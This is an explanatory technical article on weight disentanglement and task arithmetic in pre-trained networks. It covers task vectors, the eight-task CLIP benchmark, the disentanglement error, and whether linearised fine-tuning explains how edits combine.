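# Weight disentanglement in pre-trained networks

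## Fine-tuning, task vectors and the linear approximation of a network

Some pre-trained neural networks have a property called weight disentanglement. The weight changes that adapt such a network to a task affect its output only on that task's inputs, so one can add or subtract the changes for different tasks without the tasks interfering with one another. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) introduced the idea in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* to explain why people can edit a network by doing arithmetic on its weights.

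A neural network is a function f(x; θ), where x is an input such as an image and θ is the list of weights that training adjusts, often many millions of numbers. Developers commonly train a network in two stages. Pre-training on a very large, general dataset produces the pre-trained weights θ0. Fine-tuning then continues training from θ0 on a smaller dataset for one task, such as labelled photographs of traffic signs, and produces new weights θ*.

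Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave the difference a name, the task vector:

τ = θ* − θ0

The subtraction runs weight by weight, so τ is a list as long as θ0. Adding τ back to θ0 simply returns the fine-tuned network. Task addition adds the vectors of several tasks to the pre-trained weights, as in θ0 + α(τ1 + τ2), aiming to produce a single network that can do all of them. Task negation subtracts a vector, θ0 − ατ, aiming to remove the network's ability to do that task while affecting little else. The scaling coefficient α sets the size of the step. Neither operation needs further training, but both require networks of the same architecture, and in all of these experiments the networks also shared the same θ0.

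Ilharco and colleagues tested negation on GPT-2 Large, an early text generator. They fine-tuned it on online comments with high toxicity scores, which raised the share of toxic passages among a thousand generated ones from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the resulting task vector from the original network lowered its share from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly the network predicts the next word, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Subtracting a random vector of the same size had no effect, so the vector's direction matters, not just its size. Training the network directly against toxic text raised perplexity above ten billion. Negation had less effect on GPT-2 Small, where the toxic share fell only from 3.7% to 2.5%.

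The same team tested addition on image classifiers. They fine-tuned a separate copy of one network on each of eight tasks, then added the task vectors to the original network in pairs. The resulting networks kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of the two fine-tuned copies they replaced.

### The eight-task benchmark

Much of the evidence on weight disentanglement comes from those image experiments, so its reliability depends partly on how they were set up.

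The networks are CLIP models. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Each model has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into vectors. Training moved the vectors of matching images and texts closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. The benchmark uses three of the image encoders, ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14. These are vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and process the patches together. B and L stand for base and large, and the number is the patch width in pixels.

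CLIP can classify images before any fine-tuning. Its text encoder turns a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", into a vector, and each image is assigned to the class whose caption vector is most similar to the image's own. The caption vectors thus serve as the final classification layer. In *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) froze this layer and fine-tuned only the image encoder. On the three datasets they checked, freezing the layer barely reduced accuracy. This is convenient for task arithmetic because fine-tuning adds no new weights, so all task vectors cover the same parameters.

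It also makes the test easier than it looks, because the experimenter supplies each task's own caption vectors at test time. A merged network that receives a traffic sign only has to choose among 43 kinds of sign, without working out that the picture shows a traffic sign rather than a house number.

The eight tasks differ a good deal in content and size. The counts here are those of Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues.

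| Dataset | Content | Classes | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Car models | 196 | 7,330 |
| DTD | Textures | 47 | 3,384 |
| SUN397 | Scenes, such as churches and towers | 397 | 17,865 |
| EuroSAT | Satellite images of land use | 10 | 21,600 |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 43 | 23,976 |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 10 | 55,000 |
| SVHN | House numbers in street photographs | 10 | 68,257 |
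| RESISC45 | Aerial scenes | 45 | 17,010 |

Every fine-tuning run uses 2,000 steps of 128 images each, with a learning rate of 0.00001. That comes to 256,000 image views, or about 76 passes over the texture dataset and fewer than four over SVHN. Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues estimate that pre-training ViT-L/14 took around 10,000 times more compute than fine-tuning it.

For task addition, the experimenter adds all eight task vectors and multiplies the sum by a single coefficient α, choosing the value from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.05, that does best on held-out images. Separate coefficients might do better, but 21 values for each of eight tasks make about 38 billion combinations. Ilharco and colleagues found that values between 0.3 and 0.5 were often close to the best. At these values, each task receives at most half of the update from its own fine-tuning.

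Negation experiments subtract one task vector at a time and use ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, as a control task on which the network's behavior should not change. The experimenter picks the candidate value of α that lowers accuracy on the target task most while the network keeps at least 95% of its original ImageNet accuracy. For example, subtracting the traffic-sign vector from ViT-B/32 lowered its accuracy on GTSRB from 32.5% to 8.1% and on ImageNet from 63.4% to 61.4%.

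The limit on ImageNet losses is needed because adding a task vector can greatly reduce accuracy outside its own task. When Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the same encoder on traffic signs in the ordinary way, which is equivalent to adding the whole vector with α = 1, its ImageNet accuracy dropped to 39.1%. The size of the drop depends on the size and direction of the step.

Raw accuracies are hard to average over such a mixed set, because some tasks are harder than others: the ViT-B/32 specialist for Cars reaches 79.2% and the one for MNIST 99.6%. Researchers therefore also report normalised accuracy, which divides the merged network's accuracy on each task by the accuracy of the network fine-tuned on that task alone, and then averages over the T tasks:

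normalised accuracy = (1/T) Σt [ acct(θ0 + α Σs τs) / acct(θ0 + τt) ]

Here acct means accuracy on task t, and the inner sum runs over all task vectors. A merged network that classified 70% of the cars correctly would score 70/79.2, or about 88%, on that task. A weakness of this measure is that its denominator depends on the fine-tuning method, so a method that produces poor specialists can have a high normalised accuracy even if its merged network classifies fewer images correctly than another method's.

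This set-up dates from 2022 and is still in use. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) and *Dual-Tuned Experts* (2026) evaluate on the same eight tasks and on larger suites of 14 and 20 tasks, which add datasets of, for example, flowers, pets and tissue samples. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) applies the addition and negation protocol to CLIP and to T5, a family of text models.

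### The linear approximation

An early explanation of why task arithmetic works was that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the network is approximately linear in them.

Take one image x and one output of the network, say its score for "stop sign". If a single weight changes slightly, the score changes at some rate. The list of these rates, one for each weight, is the gradient ∇f(x; θ0). To predict the effect of a whole task vector on the score, multiply each weight's change by its rate and add up the products. In symbols:

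f(x; θ0 + τ) ≈ f(x; θ0) + τ · ∇f(x; θ0)

The linear approximation of a network is its first-order Taylor expansion around its pre-trained weights. It is like replacing a curve with its tangent line, which is accurate near the point of contact and less accurate further away if the curve bends.

The right-hand side also defines a model of its own, the linearised model f_lin. Doubling τ exactly doubles the change in its output. The model is linear in the weights but not in the image, because the gradient still depends on the image through every layer of the original network. A linearised model can therefore separate images in complicated ways. The functions that f_lin can represent across all values of τ form the tangent space of the network at θ0.

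Within the tangent space it is easy to work out how training on one image affects another. Suppose a training step raises the score on an image x′ by moving the weights a small distance along the gradient there, so that τ = η∇f(x′; θ0) for some small number η. Putting this τ into the formula shows that the score on another image x changes by η times

k(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ0) · ∇f(x′; θ0)

The function k is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). It measures the similarity of two images by how much a training step on one changes the network's score on the other, with zero meaning no change. Training the linearised model is essentially the same as fitting a predictor with this kernel. The output on a new image is the pre-trained output plus a weighted sum of the image's kernel similarities to the training images.

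Fine-tuning stays in the linear regime if the approximation still holds at the end of training, when τ is the complete task vector. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao et al., 2019) proved that gradient descent on infinitely wide networks follows the linearised model, and found close agreement in experiments at practical widths.

Whether the linear approximation holds for a particular pre-trained network of finite width is an empirical question. The usual argument for it is that fine-tuning barely changes the weights. That helps, but the error also depends on how sharply the function curves between the pre-trained and fine-tuned weights. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues therefore proposed a direct check called post-hoc linearisation, which puts the task vector from ordinary fine-tuning into f_lin and tests whether the result performs as well as the fine-tuned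 network.

### Why adding updates need not add skills

In the linear regime, adding τ1 + τ2 to the weights changes the output on any image by the sum of the changes that τ1 and τ2 make separately. Ilharco and colleagues connected this regime to task arithmetic. If the linear approximation holds exactly, averaging the weights of two fine-tuned networks gives the same outputs as averaging the networks' outputs. They compared the two procedures on pairs of tasks and found that the accuracies had a correlation of 0.99. This suggests that the networks were linear but does not establish it, because two classifiers can have the same accuracy and still disagree about individual images.

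No such rule holds outside the linear regime. For example, a toy network f(x) = a·b·x with weights a = b = 1 outputs x. An update that raises either weight to 2 changes the output to 2x. Applying both updates gives 3x in the linearised model but 4x in the actual network, because the two changes multiply. Real networks stack many layers of such products, with further non-linear functions in between.

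The two updates in the toy network change different weights, so they are exactly orthogonal, but they still interact. This counts against a geometric explanation for why task vectors combine with little interference. Ilharco and colleagues observed that the task vectors of different tasks are close to orthogonal, meaning that their directions in weight space barely overlap, and speculated that this limits the interference. The largest overlaps were among MNIST, SVHN and GTSRB, where reading digits matters, and between the two tasks with images taken from above.

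Starting from the same pre-trained weights helps when combining fine-tuned networks, and Song and Zheng (2026) explain why in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*. A layer's n hidden units can be put in any of n! orders without changing the function the network computes, as long as the connections are rewired to match. Two networks trained separately from scratch therefore tend to hold corresponding features in different places, and averaging their weights mixes unrelated features. Fine-tuning both networks from the same θ0 keeps their units aligned. This explains why the sum of two fine-tuned networks isn't useless, but it doesn't explain why both skills survive nearly intact.

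Even perfect linearity would not explain why adding task vectors combines skills. Suppose τ1 comes from traffic signs and τ2 from satellite images. On a photograph of a stop sign, the linearised model's output changes by τ1 · ∇f(x; θ0) + τ2 · ∇f(x; θ0), and the second term need not be small. The satellite vector could therefore ruin traffic-sign recognition even if the updates add exactly. Real networks are also non-linear in their weights, so there is no guarantee that adding two updates adds two skills, but for many pairs of these image tasks it very nearly does.

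## What weight disentanglement means and how it is measured

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues first define what it would mean for task arithmetic to work perfectly. They describe a task by its correct answers, a probability distribution over inputs, and its task support D, the set of inputs that this distribution can produce. The support of the traffic-sign task is roughly all images of German traffic signs.

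Take T tasks whose supports D1, ..., DT have no inputs in common, and add all their task vectors to the pre-trained weights, each with its own coefficient. The network has the task arithmetic property if

f(x; θ0 + Σt αtτt) = f(x; θ0 + αiτi) for every input x in Di

f(x; θ0 + Σt αtτt) = f(x; θ0) for every input x outside all the supports

On a picture of a stop sign, a network with all eight task vectors must give exactly the same output as it would with the traffic-sign vector alone. On a picture that belongs to none of the tasks, such as a portrait of a dog, it must give the same output as the pre-trained network. Both conditions must hold for every combination of coefficients in some set. The definition does not specify how large that set is, so a network may have the property for small coefficients and lose it for larger ones.

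Weight disentanglement expresses the same requirement as a sum:

f(x; θ0 + Σt αtτt) = Σt gt(x; αtτt) + g0(x)

Each function gt depends only on its own task's vector and is zero outside that task's support. The remaining function g0 depends on no task vector and is zero inside every support.

The two definitions are equivalent. Suppose the task arithmetic property holds. Let gt be the output of the network with weights θ0 + αtτt on Dt and zero elsewhere, and let g0 be the pre-trained output outside all the supports and zero inside them. At any input, only one of these functions can be nonzero, and it has the value the property requires, so the functions sum to the network's output. Conversely, suppose the sum holds and x is an image in D1. Every function except g1 is zero there, so the output is g1(x; α1τ1) whatever the other coefficients are. Setting those coefficients to zero leaves the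 output unchanged, so it equals f(x; θ0 + α1τ1). The same argument shows that outside all the supports the output is the pre-trained one.

The supports must not overlap, because otherwise no task vector could change the output on the shared inputs. Suppose an image belongs to both D1 and D2. The output with both vectors must then equal the output with τ1 alone and also the output with τ2 alone. If α1 is zero, the output with τ1 alone is the pre-trained network's output, so the network with τ2 alone must match the pre-trained network on this image. By the same reasoning, so must the network with τ1 alone. MNIST and SVHN both contain digits, but their supports do not overlap, because MNIST contains scans of handwriting while SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. Weight disentanglement does not fit an update that should affect every input, such as one that makes a text generator more polite.

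Weight disentanglement does not require a network to be linear in its weights, because each function gt in the sum can be nonlinear. Consider a toy network with weights a and b, both equal to 1 after pre-training, that outputs a²x for positive inputs and b²x for negative ones. Let one task cover the positive inputs and have a vector that raises a by 1, and let the other cover the negative inputs and have a vector that raises b by 1. The output is then (1 + α1)²x on positive inputs and (1 + α2)²x on negative ones, so each vector affects only its own task and the network is perfectly disentangled. On positive inputs, however, the linearised network outputs (1 + 2α1)x, which gives 3x instead of 4x at α1 = 1, and 5x instead of 9x at α1 = 2. Linearity is also not sufficient for weight disentanglement, as the example of the satellite vector showed.

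In this toy network each task has its own weight, but the definition does not require that either. If we replace a by u + v and b by u − v, with u = 1 and v = 0 after pre-training, the network computes the same function as before. Each task vector now changes both u and v, but the tasks still do not interfere.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call the functions g_t "spatially localized". Favero's (2025) doctoral thesis, *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, restates the definition and explains in a footnote that "spatial" refers to the input space. In that space a whole image is a single point and a region is a collection of images, so the term does not mean that each task affects one part of the picture or one part of the network. A task vector that alters every layer of the network is localised in this sense as long as it changes the output only on its own task's images.

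Weight disentanglement also differs from the older idea of feature disentanglement, in which separate directions in a network's internal representation of its inputs should correspond to separate factors of variation, such as shape and colour. Weight disentanglement concerns how a network's output changes when its weights change.

### The disentanglement error

A real network will hardly satisfy these equations exactly, so Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measure how far it departs from them. For two tasks, they define the disentanglement error as

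ξ(α1, α2) = Σt=1,2 Ex∼μt [ dist( f(x; θ0 + αtτt), f(x; θ0 + α1τ1 + α2τ2) ) ]

Here Ex∼μt means the average over inputs from task t, and dist can be any measure of the difference between two outputs. For classification, the team sets dist to 1 if the two networks predict different labels and to 0 otherwise. The error is then the share of predictions on task 1 that change when τ2 joins τ1, plus the share on task 2 that change when τ1 joins τ2.

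Suppose an experimenter has 2,048 test images for each task. Adding the other task's vector changes 102 predictions on task 1 and 205 on task 2. Then

ξ = 102/2,048 + 205/2,048 ≈ 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15

The maximum is 2, which would mean that every prediction on both tasks had changed. With samples of this size, the random error in ξ is about 0.01.

The calculation doesn't use the correct labels, but ξ does limit how much accuracy can change. In the example, adding τ2 can raise or lower accuracy on task 1 by at most five percentage points. The real effect may be much smaller, because ξ counts every changed prediction, including those that change from one wrong label to another and those that correct a mistake.

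Normalised accuracy compares the merged network with the finished specialist, which contains its whole task vector. A merged network with α = 0.3 can fall short of that specialist because the other task vectors interfere or because it contains only 30% of the update, and normalised accuracy does not separate these two causes. The disentanglement error isolates the interference because it compares networks with the same coefficient.

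Each value of ξ describes one pair of coefficients, so Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues varied both coefficients from −3 to 3 on a 20 × 20 grid. At each of the 400 points they estimated ξ from 2,048 random test images per dataset, and they plotted the results as a heatmap in which lighter colours mean lower error. The centre of the map represents the pre-trained network. Points where both coefficients are positive correspond to task addition, and negative coefficients correspond to negation. The benchmark experiments use only coefficients within the square from −1 to 1, which covers a ninth of the map.

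The error can be above zero even when one coefficient is zero. If α2 = 0, for example, ξ is the share of task 2's images on which τ1 alone changes the pre-trained network's prediction.

For the CLIP encoder ViT-B/32, the maps show a small light area of low error around the pre-trained weights for each pair of tasks. The error rises when both coefficients exceed 1, where the two vectors interact strongly. This fits the earlier finding that task addition works best with coefficients well below 1. It also fits the observation that task arithmetic works better after fine-tuning with low learning rates and few steps, which keep the weights close to θ0. For the one pair used to compare encoder sizes, textures and scenes, the light area is larger in larger encoders. These comparisons were made by looking at the maps, without a summary number. Networks that start from random weights have high error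 on the same kind of map, which is part of the evidence that pre-training produces weight disentanglement.

### What the error leaves out

The definition requires equal outputs, but researchers normally compute ξ by comparing only labels, so ξ can be zero even when tasks interfere a good deal. Suppose the traffic-sign network gives "stop" a probability of 90% and "yield" 5%, and adding the satellite vector changes these to 50% and 45%. The label is still "stop", so the image adds nothing to ξ. If the probabilities had started at 48% and 47%, a shift of one point from "stop" to "yield" would have changed the label, and the image would have counted as a full error.

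A continuous measure avoids this problem. Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, use representation drift, the squared distance between a network's last-layer outputs before and after another task vector joins. They compute it for the linearised model, where it takes a simple form. If τ′ is the new vector and α′ its coefficient, then

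drift(x) = α′² ‖J(x)τ′‖²

where J(x) collects the gradients of all the outputs at x. Drift would pick up the fall from 90% to 50%. Its weakness is that a large drift may not matter to someone who only needs the label.

Another problem is that drift can be small simply because α′ is small. By the formula, halving α′ cuts the drift to a quarter, and at α′ = 0 the drift is zero in any network, however badly its tasks interfere at larger steps. Similarly, the disentanglement error is zero at the centre of every heatmap, because the networks being compared there are all the pre-trained network. Every network has some low-error area around that point, even if it is too small to see. The useful information is how far the area extends and whether the task vectors have any worthwhile effect inside it.

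A low disentanglement error ξ and a high normalised accuracy can occur together even when task arithmetic fails. Hazimeh, Favero and Frossard (2024), in *Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models*, studied vision networks pre-trained without text and found low ξ near the pre-trained weights in all of them. For DINO, which learns from images without labels, the best scaling coefficient was zero, so adding the task vectors did not help. The unedited encoder still had a normalised accuracy of 90.9%, because each task had its own trained classification layer.

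Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues point out that a low ξ also doesn't guarantee good classification. If both fine-tuned networks classify poorly but neither task vector changes predictions on the other task, ξ is zero and the merged network is poor at both tasks. When the single-task and merged networks are both accurate, ξ must be low. If the first is right on 99% of the images and the second on 98%, they can disagree on at most 3%. For easy tasks such as MNIST, ξ therefore adds little information beyond the accuracies.

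Because ξ is a sum over two tasks, a value of 0.15 can mean moderate interference in both directions or interference in only one. ξ also covers only two task vectors at a time, while the standard benchmark adds eight. Low error for every pair does not ensure low error for all eight, because small disturbances from the seven other vectors can add up, and in a non-linear network three vectors can interact even if no two of them do.

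The largest gap between the definition and ξ concerns inputs outside both tasks. The definition requires the model to keep its pre-trained output on these inputs, but ξ is computed only on images from the two tasks. The nearest check comes from negation experiments that use ImageNet as a control, and their results suggest that the gap matters. Subtracting the whole traffic-sign vector lowered ViT-B/32's ImageNet accuracy by about 24 points, so it must have changed the prediction on at least that share of the images. A heatmap for traffic signs and textures could not reveal that damage. ImageNet is an imperfect control, though, because some of its classes, such as "street sign" and "sports car", resemble the content of the benchmark tasks.

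### Description or explanation?

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, object that the concept is only a "phenomenological description of the desired outcome" and does not explain what causes that outcome. The definition does not identify any feature of the pre-trained weights or the task vectors that would prevent interference. It therefore does not help developers choose a pre-trained network that will be easy to edit, or fine-tune it so that the resulting vectors combine well.

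This objection is largely right. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues define perfect task arithmetic by the two equations above, so their claim that weight disentanglement is the only necessary condition for task arithmetic would be true whatever real networks were like. They call the equivalence trivial themselves. Favero, a co-author of the original paper, acknowledges in the thesis that how pre-training gives rise to the property is still an open question.

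The concept is still useful, partly because it could have failed to match real networks. The original evidence for task arithmetic was about accuracy, and a merged network can be fairly accurate even if many of its individual predictions have changed. If the heatmaps had shown high error at the coefficients that work best, task addition would have been succeeding despite widespread interference, and researchers would have needed a different explanation for it.

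The definition also gives a theory of causes something exact to derive, and Liu and colleagues build their own theory on it. They assume the linear regime, where the vector of task 2 adds τ2 · ∇f(x; θ0) to the output on an image from task 1. It therefore does not interfere with task 1 if

τ2 · ∇f(x; θ0) = 0 for every x in D1

τ2 must be orthogonal to the gradients at task 1's images, so that a small step along τ2 leaves those images' scores unchanged, but the two task vectors need not be orthogonal to each other. The drift that Porrello and colleagues measure is the square of the same term, summed over the network's outputs and multiplied by α′². They use its average over a task's images as a penalty during fine-tuning.

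The derivation is narrower than the definition, however. Liu and colleagues consider only two tasks at a time, arguing that the effects of several vectors add in the linear regime, so if each effect is zero, the total is zero. This holds for exact zeros in a linear model, but it does not settle the case of eight vectors in a real network. They also concentrate on inputs inside the tasks, arguing that the same logic applies to other inputs because these should ideally not rely on any task's specialised features. That is doubtful for inputs that resemble a task's own. For example, the network may well use the same features for foreign road signs as for German ones.

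Their experiments also show the risk of judging disentanglement by accuracy alone. Liu and colleagues treat a normalised accuracy of 100% or more as ideal disentanglement in practice. On ViT-L/14, their fine-tuning method raised normalised accuracy from 89.2% to 100.1%, while the merged network's actual accuracy rose from 84.1% to 88.2%. These figures imply that the specialists' average accuracy fell from roughly 94% to 88%. If the specialists had stayed as accurate as before, the merged network's normalised accuracy would have reached only about 94%. More than half of the rise in normalised accuracy therefore came from weaker specialists. The disentanglement error at the chosen coefficient would measure more directly how often one task's vector changes the predictions on another task.

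## Does near-linear fine-tuning explain it?

Before weight disentanglement was named, the usual explanation for task arithmetic was that fine-tuning hardly leaves the linear regime. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues attribute this hypothesis to *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021), which dealt with only one task. Fine-tuning a large CLIP model on ImageNet raised its ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 86.2%, but lowered its average accuracy on five test sets of less typical images, such as sketches, from 73.4% to 68.6%. Wortsman and colleagues then averaged the pre-trained and fine-tuned weights. The resulting network outperformed both originals, scoring 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% on the other sets.

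The linear approximation would explain this success. If it holds all the way from θ0 to θ0 + τ, then

f(x; θ0 + ατ) ≈ (1 − α) f(x; θ0) + α f(x; θ0 + τ)

so averaging two sets of weights amounts to averaging the outputs of two networks, which is a long-established way to improve a classifier. Wortsman and colleagues compared the two kinds of averaging and found that both gave a good balance between ImageNet and the other test sets.

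Ilharco and colleagues extended the idea of near-linear fine-tuning to several tasks, whose changes to the output would add up. This hypothesis can be tested, because it implies that only the linear part of the network matters, so removing everything else should not reduce performance.

### Deleting the non-linear part

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this in 2023 by applying post-hoc linearisation to the three CLIP encoders on the eight benchmark tasks. With one task vector at a time, the linearised model f_lin was clearly less accurate than the fine-tuned network at every encoder size, so ordinary fine-tuning had left the linear regime.

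That alone does not refute the hypothesis about task arithmetic. Perhaps the non-linear part helps a model fine-tuned on one task but does not help when task vectors are combined. Combined vectors also have small coefficients, which make the linear approximation more accurate, because halving α halves the linear part of the change in the output but quarters the leading non-linear part. So the team repeated the addition and negation benchmarks with the same vectors in f_lin, choosing the best α separately for the ordinary and linearised models. All figures are percentages averaged over the eight tasks.

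| | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before editing | 48.4 | 55.2 | 64.4 |
| Addition: accuracy, ordinary | 71.4 | 75.5 | 85.1 |
| Addition: accuracy, linearised | 57.1 | 65.0 | 75.2 |
| Addition: normalised accuracy, ordinary | 76.5 | 80.0 | 88.8 |
| Addition: normalised accuracy, linearised | 81.9 | 85.2 | 90.0 |
| Negation: target accuracy, ordinary | 24.0 | 19.2 | 18.0 |
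| Negation: target accuracy, linearised | 14.8 | 10.8 | 12.1 |
| Negation: ImageNet accuracy, ordinary | 60.7 | 64.6 | 72.5 |
| Negation: ImageNet accuracy, linearised | 60.3 | 64.8 | 71.8 |

Ordinary task addition raised accuracy over the pre-trained network by 23.0 points on ViT-B/32 and 20.7 points on ViT-L/14. With linearisation, the gains fell to 8.7 and 10.8 points. The linear part therefore accounts for a good deal of the improvement, but the non-linear part matters for task addition too.

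The hypothesis fails even with small coefficients, and simple geometry suggests why. The sum of eight orthogonal vectors of equal length is √8, or about 2.8, times as long as each one. Real task vectors are nearly orthogonal, so with α = 0.3 the merged network lies about 0.85 of a task vector's length from θ0. That is almost as far as a specialist, so there is little reason to expect the merged network to be much closer to linear.

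Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that the gap in single-task accuracy shrinks as the encoder grows, and suggest that a network with more weights can fit the same images while changing each weight less. A much larger network might therefore fit the linear account better than these did. But the shortfall in task addition narrowed only slightly, from 10.5 points for ViT-B/16 to 9.9 for ViT-L/14.

### Less accurate but better separated

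In the table, linearisation makes the merged network less accurate, yet it raises normalised accuracy and makes negation more thorough. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues explain that a merged network's accuracy depends on both how good the specialists are and how much of their skill is kept after merging. Linearised specialists are poor, but they interfere with one another less. The heatmaps of disentanglement error are consistent with this, since the area of low error around the pre-trained weights is larger for the linearised model.

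Normalised accuracy is weak support for this explanation, because poor specialists inflate it. On ViT-B/32, the ordinary specialists seem to average about 93% accuracy and the linearised ones about 70%. We get these rough estimates by dividing merged accuracy by normalised accuracy, and they are inexact because normalised accuracy is an average of ratios. The unedited network, at 48.4%, would reach about 69% of the linearised specialists' accuracy but only 52% of the ordinary specialists'. Linearisation doesn't help if we count only improvement over the unedited network, since the ordinary merged model keeps about half of its specialists' gains and the linearised one about two fifths.

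Negation is better evidence because it only requires a vector to damage one task without damaging the rest, so weak single-task performance matters little. On ViT-B/32, subtracting vectors reduced accuracy on the target tasks to 14.8% in the linearised model and 24.0% in the non-linear one, with almost the same loss of accuracy on ImageNet. The low-error areas may be wider partly because the vectors have less effect after linearisation, but that can't explain why subtracting them lowers target accuracy further.

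One likely reason for the better negation is symmetry. In f_lin, subtracting a vector changes every output by exactly the opposite of what adding it would do. In the actual network, the leading non-linear term is

(α²/2) τᵀHτ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. This term has the same sign whether one adds or subtracts τ, so subtraction does not simply reverse what fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights using the loss on the path towards θ0 + τ, and nothing in that process controls what happens at θ0 − τ.

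The non-linear part thus supplies much of each specialist's accuracy but also seems to cause some of the interference. This is why Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained the linearised model directly, which recovers most of the lost single-task accuracy.

### Is language-model fine-tuning linear?

The 2023 test covered only image encoders, and some later work still assumes linearity. *Toward a Holistic Approach to Continual Model Merging* (2025) states that, when a pre-trained model's weights change little, fine-tuning "largely remains within the tangent space". Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues say nearly the same in their paper's background section, but their experiments then contradict it for CLIP. Favero's 2025 thesis keeps the negative conclusion, in a section heading which states that task arithmetic is not a consequence of linear fine-tuning.

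For language models, the evidence for near-linear fine-tuning is often that the weights change little. Kowsher and Chen (2026), in *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, assume the linear regime to work out which positions in a text a model needs to learn from during fine-tuning. To support this assumption, they report that the average weight change in LLaMA-3-8B stays below 0.011 in every group of weights. Small changes alone do not establish linearity, and Kowsher and Chen treat the linear analysis as a guide for designing their method, not as an exact description of fine-tuning.

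Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, measured the error in a linearised model's outputs by comparing them with those of the fine-tuned network. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a text model with 125 million parameters, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. To the usual loss they added a penalty, (λ/2)‖θ − θ0‖², that pulls the weights towards their starting values. The tasks were CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, and SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive.

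| | CoLA, λ = 0 | CoLA, λ = 10 | CoLA, λ = 50 | SST-2, λ = 0 | SST-2, λ = 10 | SST-2, λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from starting weights | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 2.52 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Difference from linearised outputs | 1.47 | 1.12 | 1.06 | 2.79 | 2.30 | 1.71 |
| Accuracy (%) | 79.7 | 79.6 | 74.6 | 91.6 | 91.2 | 89.3 |

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues conclude that a moderate penalty brings fine-tuning closer to its linear approximation with little loss of accuracy. The results for λ = 10 support that, but linearity is only loosely related to staying close to θ0. On SST-2, a penalty of 10 cut the distance from θ0 by 87% but the difference in outputs by only 17%. Penalties from 0.1 to 2 made the difference larger than with no penalty, even though the weights moved less.

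Their theory is similarly limited because it cannot guarantee that a long fine-tuning run ends in the linear regime. For training with a squared-error loss, they prove an upper bound on the difference in outputs that depends on how steep the network's output is and how quickly its gradient changes. A stronger penalty tightens the bound, but for any fixed penalty the bound keeps growing with training time. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues accept that ordinary fine-tuning does not always behave linearly, and cite earlier experiments on language models that found the same. Neither they nor Kowsher and Chen tested task arithmetic, so these results do not show how much of a merged language model's skill comes from the linear part.

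### Cross-task linearity

The failure of post-hoc linearisation leaves a puzzle. Ilharco and colleagues had found that averaging weights and averaging outputs give very similar accuracies, which looks like linear behaviour. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, describe a weaker kind of linearity that could account for this. Take two networks with weights θi and θj, fine-tuned from the same θ0 on different tasks, and let f⁽ˡ⁾ be the features at layer l, meaning the list of numbers that the layer passes on. The two networks satisfy cross-task linearity if

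f⁽ˡ⁾(x; mθi + (1 − m)θj) ≈ m f⁽ˡ⁾(x; θi) + (1 − m) f⁽ˡ⁾(x; θj)

at every layer and for every mixing weight m between 0 and 1. In other words, mixing the weights approximately mixes the features.

Zhou and colleagues tested this with two measurements. Cosine similarity shows whether the two sides of the equation point in the same direction, and a length coefficient, which should be close to 1, shows whether they have the same length. Because features of related networks may be alike anyway, the team also measured the cosine similarity between the features of the two fine-tuned networks as a baseline.

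Some of the networks were very small. One learned to read upright handwritten digits, and separate copies of it then learned digits rotated by different angles. Another learned five classes of small photographs, and its copies learned other groups of five. In the last three layers or blocks, the mixed network's features pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the mixture of the two fine-tuned networks' features. They matched that mixture much more closely than the two networks' features matched each other. The length coefficients clustered around 1. Zhou and colleagues found similar results for the vision transformers and T5 text models that Ilharco and colleagues had fine-tuned.

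Cross-task linearity can hold where post-hoc linearisation fails because the right-hand side of its equation contains the fine-tuned networks' features, which already reflect whatever each network gained from non-linear training. Post-hoc linearisation has to predict those gains from the gradient at θ0 alone.

The function w² shows the same contrast. Suppose the output is w² and fine-tuning moves the weight w from 0 to 1. The tangent at 0 is flat, so it predicts an output of 0 at w = 1, where the true value is 1. The straight line between the endpoints predicts 0.5 at the midpoint, where the true value is 0.25. The second error is a quarter of the first, even though the function is the same.

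For a single output, Zhou and colleagues derive the general version. The error of mixing is at most

m(1 − m)/2 · C · ‖θi − θj‖²

plus higher-order terms, where C is a limit on the curvature at θ0. Cross-task linearity should thus appear when the two fine-tuned networks are close together in a region where the output curves gently. They report that this quantity correlates strongly with the error they measured, and that longer pre-training makes cross-task linearity more accurate.

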